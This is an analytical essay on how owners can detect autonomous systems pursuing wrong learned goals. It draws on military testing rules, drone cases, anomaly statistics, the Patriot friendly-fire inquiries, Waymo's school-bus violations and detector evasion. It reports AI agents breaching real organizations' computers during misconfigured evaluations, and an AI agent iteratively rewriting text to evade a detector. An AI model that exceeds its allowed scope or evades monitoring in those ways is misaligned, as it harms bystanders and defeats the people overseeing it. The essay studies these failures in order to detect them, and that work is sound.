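US rules have required tests against an opponent who adapts for more than a decade. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09, set the requirement. The directive covers autonomy in weapons, including weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version.

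| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training achieve | They "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do so |
| The opponent | "adaptive adversaries" | "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Changes in enemy measures | No specific rule | A new senior review if expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved |
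| Correcting faults | New tests after any change | New tests, and proof before fielding that reprogramming is fast enough |

"Sufficient confidence" is the more honest standard, because no test can ensure a result against an opponent who hasn't yet chosen what to do, but the 2023 section on testing still begins with "to ensure". The added words about countermeasures give testers something to plan for. They also let planners leave out whatever seems unrealistic, and probably few planners would have called a 300-metre somersault a realistic countermeasure.

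The rule on new reviews has a similar weakness. It applies when *expected* countermeasures change, so it doesn't cover a measure that the enemy has hidden. For surprises, the 2023 text relies on the other safeguards. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in the weapon's environment, data and use, and that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. In urgent cases, which are likely to arise in war, a senior official can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review.

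The 2023 directive defines failure broadly enough to cover a misgeneralized goal, since the definition includes any inability to perform as intended. Its list of possible causes includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, software coding errors and unanticipated situations, among others, but not a wrong learned goal. An investigator who works through that list after a lost mission in wartime will nearly always find an enemy action that fits. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to the reconnaissance drone.

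Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), gives more detailed instructions. Developers have three sets of data, for training, tuning and testing a model, and independent testers keep a fourth that the developers never see. That set must share no examples with the others, and it must include samples both similar to and unlike the training data. Live-fire testing, which examines how lethal a system is and how well it survives attack, must include techniques for attacking AI, such as evasion, which uses inputs made to deceive the model.

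Withholding the independent fourth set from developers prevents them from tuning a model to it, but doesn't help if testers and developers share a blind spot. Under the manual, testers build the set from existing scenarios, such as those used for defence planning. If no planner has imagined radars away from the tracks, the set will contain none. The manual also calls for expanding the set over time and measuring how closely it resembles the real operating environment. Before a war, however, testers' knowledge of that environment depends on intelligence that the enemy is trying to corrupt.

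A larger omission is reinforcement learning, the method behind most demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because its testing procedures are more mature. An update is planned for when procedures for other methods mature. The manual therefore sets demanding tests for a detector trained on labelled pictures but none for an agent that learned to fly and choose routes by trial and error. The directive's general requirements would still apply to an armed agent of that kind.

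The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook isn't binding, but it covers more. For adversarial testing, it recommends simulated enemies that probe a system repeatedly and vary their attacks as testers learn more. The main limitation it lists is that assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats. According to the guidebook, complete testing before fielding is often impossible because the uses are complex and many serious failures are very rare. It therefore recommends continuing to test after the system enters service, with data logging, regular trials in realistic scenarios and "red teams" that try to make the system fail.

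One hypothetical in the guidebook comes close to describing a proxy goal. A vehicle that continues to learn in the field gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, yet it could make the vehicle avoid large areas of harmless ground. Testers are supposed to evaluate whether such an adaptation was appropriate and how it affects the mission, but they could do so only if they kept observing the vehicle after it entered service. An enemy who noticed the behavior first could use brown paint to keep the vehicle out of an area.

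Analysis on paper can also find problems that nobody has staged. The guidebook describes system-theoretic process analysis, in which experts map who or what controls each part of a system and ask how each command could cause harm. A team applied it to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. The quality of the results depends on the experts, who can trace only the dangers they think of, but the analysis doesn't require a test range or a jammer.

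All of this needs staff, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The military services run most tests themselves, so the order didn't halve the amount of testing. But the office oversees test plans for major weapons, and a smaller staff has less time to check what each plan holds fixed.

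### A successful strike in the snow

A demonstration in Sweden in January 2026 shows how much a successful trial can leave untested. BAE Systems Bofors is developing ALMA, a cheap loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then attacks), with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone flew over a snow-covered test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but didn't intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

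The trial varied something important by making the drone choose among several objects instead of flying to a single one. But TechRadar's account mentions no decoys and no opponent who hid or disguised the vehicle. The drone's radio link also stayed up throughout. Tom's Hardware reports that the mission didn't need the link, but a trial with the link intact is weak evidence of what would happen if an opponent cut it. TechRadar nevertheless describes a drone that can work without a link as essentially immune to jamming. Processing images on board removes the need for a radio link, but it wouldn't protect satellite navigation, if the drone uses it.

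On that range, the drone might have flown the same path whether its rule was "attack the most valuable vehicle" or "attack the largest dark shape on the snow." Nothing suggests that it was following the second rule, and engineers may well have written the ranking themselves, in which case it isn't a learned goal. But one successful strike can't show which rule the drone followed, and neither could fifty more with the same vehicles in the same positions.

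Tom's Hardware also describes what it treats as a separate arctic trial by Scaleout, flown at −18 °C with a different airframe. Scaleout lists a range of 5 kilometres for this trial and target types that include command vehicles and missile launchers. The drone had no depth sensor, so it could estimate distance from the apparent size of an object whose true size it assumed:

$$\hat{d}=\frac{fH}{h}$$

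Suppose a drone estimates its distance to a vehicle as $fH/h$, where $H$ is the vehicle's assumed height, $h$ is its height in the image and $f$ is a constant of the camera. If an enemy builds a decoy at four fifths of full scale and places it 400 metres away, the formula gives 500 metres. The absolute error shrinks as the drone approaches, so it would matter more for reporting the target's position to other units than for the last seconds of an attack. Testing in cold and snow wouldn't reveal this weakness, and neither would testing against real vehicles, because they match the assumed height. To find it, a tester would have to think of building an undersized decoy.

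In a third test, which Scaleout described in June 2026, the company did interfere with communications, degrading and then cutting the connection to a computer in its Uppsala laboratory. The computer continued to analyse images at full speed and stored its results. When the connection returned, it sent them in order of priority, with critical alerts ahead of reports that its data had drifted. This design is useful to an owner who wants to notice a wrong goal, since it preserves evidence from the period without contact. But the machine has to survive to reconnect, and a munition that explodes on its target can't send a report afterwards.

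Scaleout mainly handles unfamiliar conditions by adapting its models quickly. The Ukrainian news site 24tv, relaying an Ars Technica report, says the company's software can use new sensor data to adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day. This is close to the rapid reprogramming that the 2023 directive requires. But if engineers can replace a model in a day, the evidence from last month's exercise is about a model that is no longer in use. Retraining on new images might also leave an old goal in place, as a second stage of training did in Brown and Young's mazes.

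### When a test reaches real targets

The reverse error occurs when a test includes more of the real world than its designers intended. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. In a hacking evaluation, an agent is supposed to attack machines that the testers have set up. If the testers leave a route to the open internet, an agent that competently pursues its assigned task can break into someone else's computers.

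Such an incident has the same ambiguity as a failure in the field. The agent may have had the intended goal and falsely believed that every machine it could reach was part of the test. Or it may have learned to complete the task even outside the test, which looks the same as staying within bounds when evaluations are properly sealed. Calling the test misconfigured identifies an error by the people who set it up, but doesn't settle whether an agent with the right goal would have stopped when it saw signs that the organization was real.

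Testers will reasonably respond to breaches like these with stricter isolation, such as closed networks and simulated targets. Those precautions protect bystanders, as the limits on jamming do, but they also remove some of the conditions an agent will meet outside testing.

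## Telling a wrong goal from enemy interference

If exercises don't reveal a proxy goal, the owner has to find it among failures in service, most of which have other causes. How long that takes depends on how many failures the enemy's interference adds and how much more often the wrong goal causes a failure in combat.

### Counting anomalies

All the rates in this calculation are invented. Call a mission an anomaly if it goes wrong and the owner doesn't know why. In every 1,000 missions flown by some fleet of drones, a wrong goal causes 1 anomaly, and faults in hardware or software cause 4. Enemy interference causes none in peace and 95 in war. If all anomalies look alike, the chance that a given one is due to the wrong goal is

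$$\text{peace: }\frac{1}{1+4}=20\%\qquad\qquad \text{war: }\frac{1}{1+4+95}=1\%$$

An investigator who blamed the enemy for every wartime anomaly would be right 95% of the time and would never find the wrong goal.

But the owner can also count anomalies without diagnosing any of them. Let $g$ be the rate of anomalies that the wrong goal causes and $b$ the rate of all others. Over $n$ missions the owner expects $bn$ other anomalies, and chance makes that number vary by about $\sqrt{bn}$, the standard deviation for rare, independent events. The wrong goal adds $gn$ on top. The excess grows in proportion to $n$ while the random variation grows only with its square root, so the excess eventually stands out. Requiring it to be three times the random variation gives

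$$gn=3\sqrt{bn}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{9b}{g^{2}}$$

With that margin, an owner who raises an alarm when the count is about 1.6 standard deviations above normal will catch the excess about nine times in ten, and will raise a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no excess.

In peace, $b$ is 0.004 and $g$ is 0.001, so the owner needs 36,000 missions to detect the excess. In war, $b$ rises to 0.099 and the owner needs 891,000. At 100 missions a day, detection would take about a year in peace and 24 years in war.

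This comparison holds $g$ fixed, but an enemy who creates distinguishing situations would raise it. If combat raises $g$ tenfold, to 0.01, the owner needs only about 8,900 missions, or three months of flying.

| | Peace | War, same $g$ | War, tenfold $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other anomalies per 1,000 missions | 4 | 99 | 99 |
| Wrong-goal anomalies per 1,000 missions | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a given anomaly is due to the wrong goal | 20% | 1% | 9% |
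| Missions needed to detect the excess | 36,000 | 891,000 | 8,910 |
| Wrong-goal anomalies by that time | 36 | 891 | 89 |

Because the formula squares $g$, interference delays detection only if $b$ grows faster than the square of $g$. In this example $b$ grows about 25-fold, so a fivefold rise in $g$ would cancel the masking.

The last row is less favorable to the view that war exposes wrong goals. The number of wrong-goal anomalies before detection is $gn = 9b/g$, which falls only as $1/g$. In the right-hand column, the owner detects the excess four times sooner than in peace but has suffered two and a half times as many wrong-goal failures by then.

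The excess in the count also isn't enough to establish that the agent has a wrong goal, because a new kind of jamming or a bad batch of cameras would produce the same excess.

### An enemy who keeps changing the rate

The formula works only if the owner knows $b$. If the estimate of $b$ is wrong by as much as $g$, flying more missions doesn't help, because the error grows as fast as the excess. With the invented rates, the owner can tolerate an error of nearly 25% in $b$ in peace. In war the limit is 1% if $g$ stays the same and 10% if $g$ rises tenfold. Probably no armed force could know the effect of enemy interference that precisely, and an adaptive adversary changes it from month to month.

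Ukraine's counts of Russian long-range drones give some idea of how unstable such a rate is. Its Air Force has reported some of these drones as "location lost". Romanenko (2024), in *Russians increasingly deploy unidentified drones alongside Shaheds, Air Force reports*, relays spokesman Yurii Ihnat's definition of the term as a tracked drone that disappears from radar, usually because it ran out of fuel or electronic warfare made it crash. The Insider defines the category as drones that electronic warfare neutralized plus decoys that fell without causing harm. Romanenko also passes on a report that the foam Gerbera drone is so badly made that it may crash on its own. The category therefore describes an outcome whose possible causes include interference, faults and decoys working as Russia intended.

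Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* attributes the lost drones to electronic warfare and reports that their share doubled in two months. Its source is the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. The table also includes figures from Romanenko, Obozrevatel (2024), Janes and the Institute for Science and International Security.

| Date | Launched | Shot down | Location lost | Share lost |
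|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 | 23 | 22% |
| 4–5 October 2024 | 13 | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| 29 November 2024 | 132 | 88 | 41 | 31% |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 | 50 | 45% |
| Early 2025, total | 15,011 | 9,051 | 5,250 | 35% |
| 16–17 June 2025 | 440 | 262 | 166 | 38% |

Ukrinform's comparison uses the first and fourth rows. The other rows make the trend look much less steady, although the night with 77% involved only 13 drones. The share rose by 14 percentage points between 29 November and 1–2 December. If the drones' fates were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. Better jamming or a larger share of decoys could explain the rise. Either way, it is 14 times the one-point excess that the invented wrong goal causes in the worst column above.

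Record-keeping can also change the rate. Drones that crossed a Ukrainian region without striking it used to drop out of the statistics, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026). Pavlo Yelizarov, the Air Force's deputy commander, said the regions had been relieved that nobody would blame them in the morning. The Air Force now counts how many drones enter and leave each region. Some reports no longer separate the categories. Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense downs 87 of 113 Russian drones* gives one figure for drones that the defenders "shot down or suppressed".

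An owner can partly avoid needing to know $b$ by flying two kinds of drone over the same area on the same nights, one with the learned agent and one with a conventional program. Interference that affects both equally cancels out when the owner compares their results. This takes more flights, about $18b/g^2$ missions with each kind, because both counts now vary at random. The two kinds also need the same airframe, radio and receiver. Otherwise jamming may affect one more than the other because of its hardware, and the owner would wrongly conclude that their goals differ.

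### The V2U and the missing evidence

Even a perfect count requires the owner to know which missions failed. In combat the owner often doesn't, because it doesn't know where the real targets were. The aircraft that could have recorded the failure is often wrecked in territory the enemy controls.

Russia's V2U, a small attack drone with an onboard AI computer, combines all of these problems. Ukraine's military intelligence published details of it in June 2025, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) repeats them with the caveat "if these reports are true". The fullest public analysis is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It reports that V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for a mobile phone network,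 while those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. United24 Media reports that an earlier version let an operator take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card. A September 2026 overview in Salon repeats the finding about the late-2025 drones and adds that nobody has a reliable estimate of how many drones with autonomous functions are in use.

Without a modem, the V2U has no control link to jam, which lowers $b$ in the formula, but its owner also can't observe the mission. A V2U that works as intended explodes, and one that fails usually falls on the Ukrainian side. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes Ukrainian and allied analysts identifying the components of crashed drones. Ukraine can therefore examine the drone without knowing its orders, while Russia, which gave the orders, doesn't know what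 the drone saw. Calibre Defence points out that outsiders don't know what the V2U was trained to engage, which makes its target selection hard to assess.

CSIS reports a reconnaissance version of the V2U that lands by parachute, so Russia could read its recordings. Ukrainian analysts have recovered some of the V2U's software and may be able to run its image recognition on pictures they choose. If they can, they might discover a learned error in the drone's behavior before Russia does. Nothing published shows that they have done this.

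CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 that resembles the pursuit of a wrong goal but has other possible explanations. Seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones select targets by themselves and make decisions as a group. But V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. If the software redirected them, Russia may have wanted the drones to attack any vehicles they came across, in which case they were pursuing the intended goal, with terrible results. The image recognition may also have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones, which would be a false belief rather than a wrong goal. Such a mistake is plausible because, according to CSIS, the drone's trained network relies on contrast, shape and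 motion rather than on classifying what it sees.

To choose among these explanations, an investigator would need the mission file and a log of what each drone detected. CSIS's account contains neither, and it doesn't explain how anyone outside Russia knew the original plan. It also gives no reason to think the V2U learned a goal in training. The drone's engineers may have written a rule to attack whatever the network reports.

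An expert quoted by UNN warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make a "system error" and begin to act against its purpose, endangering friendly troops or civilians. The warning is reasonable, but "system error" could mean a wrong goal, a false position, lost competence or a broken part, and inspecting the damage would often not be enough to tell which. Secrecy also keeps some of the remaining evidence from the public. Ukraine's Air Force now plans to limit what its morning reports disclose about ballistic missiles, according to *Air Force to restrict ballistic missile data in morning reports*.

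### Friendly aircraft and the Patriot in 2003

Investigators made much more progress when the victims were on their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air and missile defense batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. On 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In a third case, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy system and attacked its radar.

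Investigators knew what the targets were. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry also had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage, and witness statements from both countries, and the US Army shared information openly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes what the board could reconstruct from this evidence. The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent the coded radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and the aircraft didn't answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

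The board concluded that eight factors contributed:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered types from all over the world and not just Iraq's.
- The rules of engagement didn't protect friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.
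- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the crew didn't know about, most likely a failed power supply that triggered no cockpit warning.
- The planners of the return route hadn't taken the Patriots' positions into account.
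- The instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's IFF failure and found no negligence. The British inquiry agrees on the events, but most of the factors it lists concern the American battery. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

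A US Army briefing had already identified part of the training problem in July 2003. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. It found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, that air defence systems shared too little information, and that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which Patriots engaged 9 ballistic missiles in the same skies as some 41,000 coalition sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control.

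Two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Under the same conditions, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5% chance of producing such a shootdown. The IFF weakness, by contrast, had appeared in many training exercises before it killed people, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

The Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, so these cases involve no learned goal. They do show how much evidence an official finding requires, and even then the findings have gaps. The Defense Science Board says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of failure. The British board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission, and it inferred the IFF fault from the missing replies. These inquiries took place because friendly aircrew died,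 but a drone that misses a radar may never prompt one.

### Replaying the failure

The British board also concluded that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement, and that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The owner of a learned agent can test claims like these with a replay test. Engineers take the inputs that the agent recorded on the failed mission, correct the inputs they suspect were wrong, and run the same software again to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

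The drone photographed an empty clearing while the radar stood among trees two kilometres away. Each possible cause predicts different results.

| What the engineers change | If the position was false | If snow defeated the drone | If it learned to fly to the ends of tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Misses the radar | Misses the radar | Misses the radar |
| Correct the position | Finds the radar | Misses the radar | Misses the radar |
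| Remove the snow from the images | Misses the radar | Finds the radar | Misses the radar |
| Move the track but not the radar | Searches the same area | Searches the same area | Follows the track |

The last change matters most, because a drone that fails every other test may have several problems. But if it follows the track wherever the engineers put it, they have positive evidence of the proxy goal. Researchers studying KataGo did something similar when they edited single stones. If the fault is in the hardware, the replayed software issues sensible commands that the real aircraft didn't carry out, for instance because its camera mount had jammed.

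For this test, the engineers need the inputs as the agent received them, which means the full sensor data and not a compressed video. If the agent has a memory or makes random choices, they need its internal state too. They need the exact software version that flew, so an owner who updates its models every few days has to archive every version. They also have to know the true values to correct the recording. They may be able to reconstruct the drone's real position from its inertial system, but the radar's position has to come from intelligence. The CIA's reviewers, who didn't have the RQ-170, couldn't even reproduce its malfunction.

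The recording also doesn't show what would happen after the corrected agent does something new. A drone with the right coordinates would turn toward the woods, which the real drone never photographed. Engineers can avoid this problem by checking only the next command at each recorded moment, which shows whether the drone would have turned but not whether it would have found the radar. To learn that, they need a simulator, where the drone may fail because the simulated trees don't look enough like real ones.

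A replay can also give the wrong answer, and this matters more in war. Suppose (with another invented number) that the test correctly identifies or rules out a wrong goal 95% of the time. In peace, a positive result raises the chance that an anomaly is due to a wrong goal from 20% to 83%. In the wartime case with $g$ unchanged, it raises the chance from 1% to only 16%, which is lower than the peacetime figure before any test. A second positive result from a different correction would raise it to 78% if the two tests' errors are independent.

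Replays help more when the owner runs them on every anomaly and counts only those that test positive. This removes 95% of the other anomalies and keeps 95% of those due to the wrong goal. The number of wartime missions needed falls from 891,000 to about 49,000 if $g$ is unchanged, and from 8,910 to roughly 500 if $g$ has risen tenfold. But the owner needs a usable recording of each anomaly. If only one in ten recordings survives, and those are a random sample, both reduced numbers rise tenfold.

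The failed drones that return usually won't be a random sample of all that failed. A reconnaissance drone with a wrong goal tends to come home with useless photographs, whereas one that the enemy has jammed may crash on the way. Suppose that in 1,000 wartime missions the one wrong-goal drone returns, along with two of the four faulty drones and five of the 95 that met interference. The wrong goal then accounts for one in eight of the failures whose recordings the owner can examine, compared with one in a hundred of all failures. In that case, the loss of drones would make the wrong goal easier to find, which supports the view that combat exposes it. A one-way munition doesn't come home, and if it carries no modem, like the late-2025 V2U, any recording it made stays in the wreck for the enemy to collect.

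## Comparison with civilian use

A wrong goal should be easier to notice in civilian use than in combat. A driverless taxi that breaks a traffic law usually drives back to its depot with its recordings intact, and it makes its mistakes in front of other drivers, police officers and cameras. Driverless cars in the United States can be used to test this claim, because federal rules require their operators to report crashes and one company's cars repeated the same mistake in public for months.

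### What American operators must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, issued a Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The order applies to companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving systems, which drive without a human, or with "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to a 2026 filing by NHTSA.

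Under NHTSA's crash reporting order, a company must report a crash on a public road if its system was active during the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag, among other triggers (PolicyRisk, *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*). Since a 2025 amendment, a tow alone no longer triggers a report for driver-assistance cars. Consumer Reports objects in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that regulators need more data. In 2026 NHTSA invited comments on extending and modifying the order, and Consumer Reports (2026) submitted its own in May.

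States add their own rules. Texas, which has allowed driverless cars since 2017, now requires their operators to register with the state, prepare emergency plans with local police and take part in a public engagement portal, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

The federal order is poorly suited to finding wrong goals because it relies on crashes. An agent that misgeneralizes its goal keeps its skills, which for a car include avoiding collisions. The CoinRun agent, for example, still avoided obstacles as it ran past the coin. Crash reports will therefore mostly capture cases of lost competence, and a car that competently does the wrong thing may never appear in them. The best-documented repeated failure of American driverless cars involved no collisions.

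### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo driverless taxi in Georgia passed a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. The Georgia report prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to look through video from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. By 20 November the district had found 19 such cases since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, as it told the company in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025).

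The district installed cameras on all its buses in 2016 to fine drivers who pass illegally, not to watch driverless cars. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August. Waymo's 19 cases were about 0.3% of that. If violations are independent, a total of 6,700 would vary by about 80 through chance alone, so nobody could have found the problem by watching the total. It became visible when the reviewers sorted the videos by operator. The other violations came from thousands of different people, while the Waymo cars all ran one company's software, so 19 cases were enough to suggest a common cause.

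Waymo explained the problem in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release of 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that it was in the bus's way. The fix prioritized staying stopped over getting out of the way.

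The company says that its own monitoring found the first such event on 22 September, and that its engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such cases. At the Austin district's average rate, about ten passings would have occurred there between mid-September and the end of October. That is a rough estimate of how many incidents a well-equipped owner, with access to every car and every recording, needed to find the cause.

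The fix reached all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The district complained that five of its 19 cases came after Waymo had assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, so the five cases were weaker evidence of a failed fix than they seemed. On 24 November Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school times and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. The company declined to suspend service. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers do. The published counts can't confirm or refute that, because they don't include how often Waymo cars met a stopped bus.

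Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after the rollout ended. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. Allowing for the holidays, that is perhaps one per school week, compared with 1.5 before.

At least one of these later cases had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus on 12 January and stayed there while other vehicles passed. The car then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove on. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal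 School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding in its headline, since the board hasn't yet determined a cause. The question also suggests that the car could not confidently identify signals that were in plain view of the bus's cameras. On video, this failure would look much like those in September.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. The Austin figures up to January don't show a majority after the fix, so the regulator must be counting later cases or cases from elsewhere. If Waymo's reply is accurate, it is good evidence that some later change worked, because at one passing per school week, the roughly 20 school weeks between March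 and November should have produced about 20 citations in Austin alone.

Nobody has shown that the Waymo car's behavior around the bus was goal misgeneralization. Waymo says a false prediction triggered a rule that its engineers had written, and the rule wrongly outranked another one. A car that had learned "keep out of the bus's way" as a proxy for "drive safely around buses" could have looked the same on camera. Only Waymo has the recordings and software that could settle the question, so outsiders have to rely on its explanation.

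The outsiders showed that the failure was still happening after the company thought it had ended. They could do so because a law clearly defined the failure and the cameras belonged to someone else. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that places without bus cameras probably have uncounted cases. This is hard to dispute, since Austin's bus drivers had reported none of the 19 cases there.

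Civilian operators, unlike armed forces, can also avoid unfamiliar conditions. KEDT reports that Waymo and Tesla have concentrated on the warm southern states. Waymo also recalled vehicles in May 2026 after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio. Such caution protects the public but keeps beta low, so a wrong goal that appears only in snow could go undetected for years.

### Civilian opponents who adapt

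Civilian systems have opponents too, although most of them only want a better result for themselves. Computer scientists call this strategic classification: people know how a system sorts them and change their behaviour to get the outcome they prefer. Let $f(z)$ be the benefit a person receives when the system sees features $z$, and let $c(x,z)$ be the cost of changing from the true features $x$ to $z$. The person presents

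$$x'=\arg\max_{z}\,\big[f(z)-c(x,z)\big]$$

A bank has to choose its lending rule first, and a loan applicant might respond by moving money into an account just before the bank checks it. An enemy who parks radars away from the ends of tracks solves the same problem, weighing the benefit of the drone's failure against the inconvenience of parking in the woods.

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, studied this contest in software that distinguishes AI-written text from human writing. They used abstracts of scientific papers and had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, play the evader. The agent wrote instructions for rewriting AI text, saw how the detector labelled the results, and revised the instructions until the text consistently passed as human. It needed no access to the detector's internals.

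Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 96% of ordinary AI text but only 27% of the rewritten text. Ren and colleagues then played three rounds with detectors they could train themselves. One was a conventional detector, retrained before each round on all the AI text from earlier rounds. The other adapted to the text it was judging. The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of AI text and the share of human text that a detector labels correctly.

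| Detector and test | AI text caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, ordinary AI text | 96% | 98% |
| Pangram, text rewritten to evade it | 27% | 64% |
| Conventional detector, final round | 49% | 69% |
| Adaptive detector, final round | 99% | 94% |

The adaptive detector starts with known human texts and a batch of new texts of unknown origin. It learns to accept the known texts as human while accepting as few of the new ones as possible. This works because evaders who use the same tool produce similar text, and a group of similar texts stands out even when no single one does. Similarly, an investigator with photographs of ten empty clearings could notice that all of them are at the ends of tracks. The method would do worse against evaders who varied their approach, and it can't work at all if AI text becomes indistinguishable from human writing. The evaders were simulated,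 and they attacked a fixed version of the detector, although Ren and colleagues think one that kept adapting would be harder to attack.

Ordinary changes in AI models and human writing reduced the accuracy of detection by a comparable amount. When OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the model's abstracts as fully or partly AI-written. A new version of Pangram in May detected considerably more. Pangram itself reported a rate of 99.5% for the same model, and the reason for the difference is unclear. In another experiment, a widely used method for estimating the share of AI text was trained on abstracts written by 2010. It then estimated that 15% of sentences in 2020 abstracts were AI-written, when the true share was close to zero.

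A text detector has no learned goal in the relevant sense, so these are failures of recognition rather than goal misgeneralization. They are still relevant to detecting misgeneralization because the detector's owner doesn't know which of the submitted texts a machine wrote. A student falsely accused of cheating will complain, but one who evades the detector has no reason to tell anyone, so the owner hears only about the first kind of error. The reconnaissance drone's owner likewise never hears about the radar in the woods, but here this happens without war or secrecy.

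### How much feedback combat provides

Combat can supply far more evidence than a taxi service. Drone crews film their flights, and a unit whose drones keep missing has an urgent reason to find out why. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected 2 million hours of footage from more than 15,000 crews since 2022. Ukraine also gives units points they can exchange for equipment when they confirm strikes on video, while few civilian operators reward their users for documenting results.

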